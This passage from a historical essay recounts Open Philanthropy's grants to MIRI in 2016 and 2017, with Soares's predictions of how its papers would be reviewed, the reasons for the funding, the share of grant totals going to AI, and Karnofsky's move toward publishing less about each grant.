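MIRI had expected a lukewarm response. Before the reviews, Beckstead asked Nate Soares, its executive director, to predict them. Soares published his predictions that September in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project’s Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent MIRI Papers* (2016). For the outside reviewers, he gave these probabilities:

| Paper | Outside reviewers | Bad | Meh | Good |
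|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Inductive Coherence* | 2 | 20% | 60% | 20% |
| *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays* | 2 | 35% | 57% | 8% |
| *Optimal Predictors* | 2 | 40% | 35% | 25% |
| *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL* | 1 | 25% | 65% | 10% |

The expected number of good reviews was therefore 2 × (0.20 + 0.08 + 0.25) + 0.10, or about one out of seven. Soares also thought the selection undersold MIRI. He saw the first two papers as a single result, interesting mainly because of how they fitted together. He would have given a paper that Open Philanthropy left out a better than 40 percent chance of a good review.

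MIRI had warned that reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made real progress, because they wouldn't have time for enough discussion. If that is right, the reviews are weak evidence about MIRI's progress, but donors also have hardly any way to judge it, which was one of Karnofsky's complaints in 2012. Soares hoped that judging the work would become easier as MIRI built a record of problems solved or not solved.

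The reviewers and Soares also disagreed about what the research was for. One advisor expected real AI systems to rely on rules of thumb rather than proofs, and added that people might build tools instead of agents, much as Karnofsky had argued in 2012. Soares answered that a rule of thumb probably won't work well if it approximates a method that doesn't work, and that it made little difference whether the system was a tool. He suspected that he and the advisors disagreed mainly because they had different views on how hard it would be to make a very capable system safe without a principled understanding of its reasoning, and on whether basic research could influence which kind of transformative AI came first. The reviews couldn't settle either question, since both depended on what future AI would be like.

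### Why MIRI got the money anyway

Open Philanthropy considered giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years, enough to hire four to six more researchers. Beckstead, Dewey and Karnofsky decided against it mainly because of their doubts about the research, but still thought giving $500,000 was better than giving nothing.

Open Philanthropy wasn't confident in its assessment of MIRI's work, and thought that if it had underrated that work, few other funders would make up for the mistake. It believed MIRI would bring more technical people into the field without drawing many away from better places, and that the field would benefit from some researchers who were unusually pessimistic about standard methods. It also thought MIRI's newer work on machine learning might turn out better than the research it had reviewed.

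Other reasons for the grant had little to do with what MIRI might discover. The staff and advisors generally agreed that it deserved some money for writing about the value alignment problem in depth since at least 2001, when almost nobody else was doing so. The grant also partly compensated MIRI's senior staff for their time on the review. These are decent reasons to pay an organisation, but paying for past work doesn't by itself reduce a future risk.

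The staff thought they could have justified any sum from nothing to $1.5 million a year. They chose the amount they felt best signalled that they saw substantial value in MIRI but did not want to endorse it by meeting all its needs. MIRI spent about $2 million a year and had at least $2.4 million in reserve, so it could have survived without the grant.

Karnofsky was now helping to fund MIRI, which he had told donors to avoid in 2012. He and his colleagues were still unconvinced by its main work, still wanted it to have more contact with mainstream researchers, and thought its undiplomatic way of talking about AI risk had made some of those researchers less willing to work on the problem. But in 2012 he had thought that MIRI, if it affected the risk of extinction at all, would probably increase it. By 2016 his chief complaint about the research was that it might achieve little. He also no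 longer believed that withholding money was the best way to help.

In October 2017 Open Philanthropy renewed its support for MIRI with $3.75 million over three years, two and a half times as much per year as before. An outstanding machine learning researcher with an interest in AI safety had written a very positive review of logical induction, the result that outsiders hadn't been able to read in 2016. Staff had not previously found anyone of that standing who was as excited about MIRI's technical work. They were also less worried that a large grant would look like a special endorsement, because they had since made several other AI grants.

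Overall, the advisors' views still left the staff sceptical, but they were now more confident that MIRI had a "nontrivial chance" of producing something extremely valuable. That is a typical argument for hits-based giving. However, one enthusiastic review is limited evidence for such a grant, and staff acknowledged that they would not generally make one to another laboratory for that reason alone.

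### Money and staff time after a year

Karnofsky had promised a review of progress on AI and the use of staff time, and he covered both briefly in his annual account of Open Philanthropy's work in early 2017. He wrote that the team felt much better informed about AI and still found the cause highly promising, but could not yet point to any tangible impact. Dewey would keep working on it full-time, while Karnofsky, Beckstead and Helen Toner, who had by then joined the staff, would keep giving it part of their time.

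According to Karnofsky, this work "did not require cutting or suspending any other top-priority work" in 2016. That is milder than the "major opportunity costs" he had predicted, but it doesn't rule out cuts to lower-priority work. Staff spent less time than planned on cost-effectiveness estimates, forecasting and the history of philanthropy. Karnofsky didn't blame AI for this, and the separation from GiveWell had also taken up a lot of time. He again didn't say how many hours the team had spent on AI, so outsiders could not compare that time with what the team had learned.

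In March 2018 Karnofsky reported that staff had completed a fuller internal assessment of the AI grants, a "portfolio review" covering their impact, the lessons learned and what to expect in future. He did not give the conclusions, but said Open Philanthropy might publish a summary later.

The grant totals were public:

| Focus area | Recommended in 2016 | Recommended in 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| AI risk | $11 million | $40 million |
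| Biosecurity | $21 million | $15 million |
| Criminal justice reform | $20 million | $20 million |
| Farm animal welfare | $15 million | $20 million |
| AI's share of these four | 16% | 42% |

AI went from the smallest of the four areas in 2016 to the largest in 2017 because Open Philanthropy recommended $30 million for OpenAI that year. Without that grant, AI would have received about $10 million, or 15 percent of the total for the four areas, almost the same share as in 2016. Karnofsky had guessed that each area would get a broadly similar amount in both years. He was right about the other three areas, and about AI apart from the OpenAI grant.

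Open Philanthropy also funded other areas, such as scientific research, which received more than $30 million in 2017. AI's share was a little over a quarter of the sum of the amounts Karnofsky listed for that year, excluding GiveWell's charities and related grants.

### Publishing less about each grant

Ten days after MIRI announced its grant, Open Philanthropy told readers to expect fewer explanations like the one it had written for MIRI. It had generally published an in-depth account of most grants, but said this would "no longer be the default". Karnofsky (2016) gives the reasons in *Update on How We’re Thinking About Openness and Information Sharing*. He also preferred the term "openness" from then on, because "transparency" suggested that Open Philanthropy would explain nearly everything.

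AI was one of his main examples. He had spent more than 70 hours writing and revising two posts about it, with help from many other people, and the posts still gave only a broad outline of the team's reasons. Readers who had seen only part of the case rarely sent useful criticism. Public statements about AI could also hurt Open Philanthropy's reputation, since some people might think it was alarmist and against technology, and others might think it was obsessed with technology.

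Some of the other reasons applied less to AI. A group campaigning for a new law may want to hide its plans from opponents, but mathematicians working on logical uncertainty rarely need to. Open Philanthropy had also stopped having program officers write one document for both colleagues and the public, so other staff had to write the public version separately.

In *Some Thoughts on Public Discourse*, Karnofsky writes that he has come to see fewer benefits and more drawbacks in public debate. He is convincing about the drawbacks, but his argument about the benefits is partly circular, because readers can't criticise reasons they haven't seen, and their silence then becomes a reason to publish less. He planned to rely on the people who knew each subject best for criticism. AI safety was a small field, and many of those people were his friends, advisors or possible grantees.

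Open Philanthropy kept its public database of grants and its annual reviews, so outsiders could still see where its money went. It promised to go on explaining its major choices and many individual grants. For other grants, it would usually publish only the date, amount and recipient, with a link to its general reasons for working in that area. Karnofsky expected to delay even these basic facts in a few sensitive cases. He also noted that program officers tended not to publish notes of conversations with close contacts, including some of the most influential conversations about AI.

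Open Philanthropy gave MIRI, a research institute, $500,000 in 2016 and published its doubts about the institute's research, along with anonymous reviews of three of the papers. Without these, readers might well have assumed that it admired the research. In 2017 Open Philanthropy explained the much larger renewal in a few paragraphs, without naming the researcher whose praise had strongly influenced the decision or quoting what that person had written.
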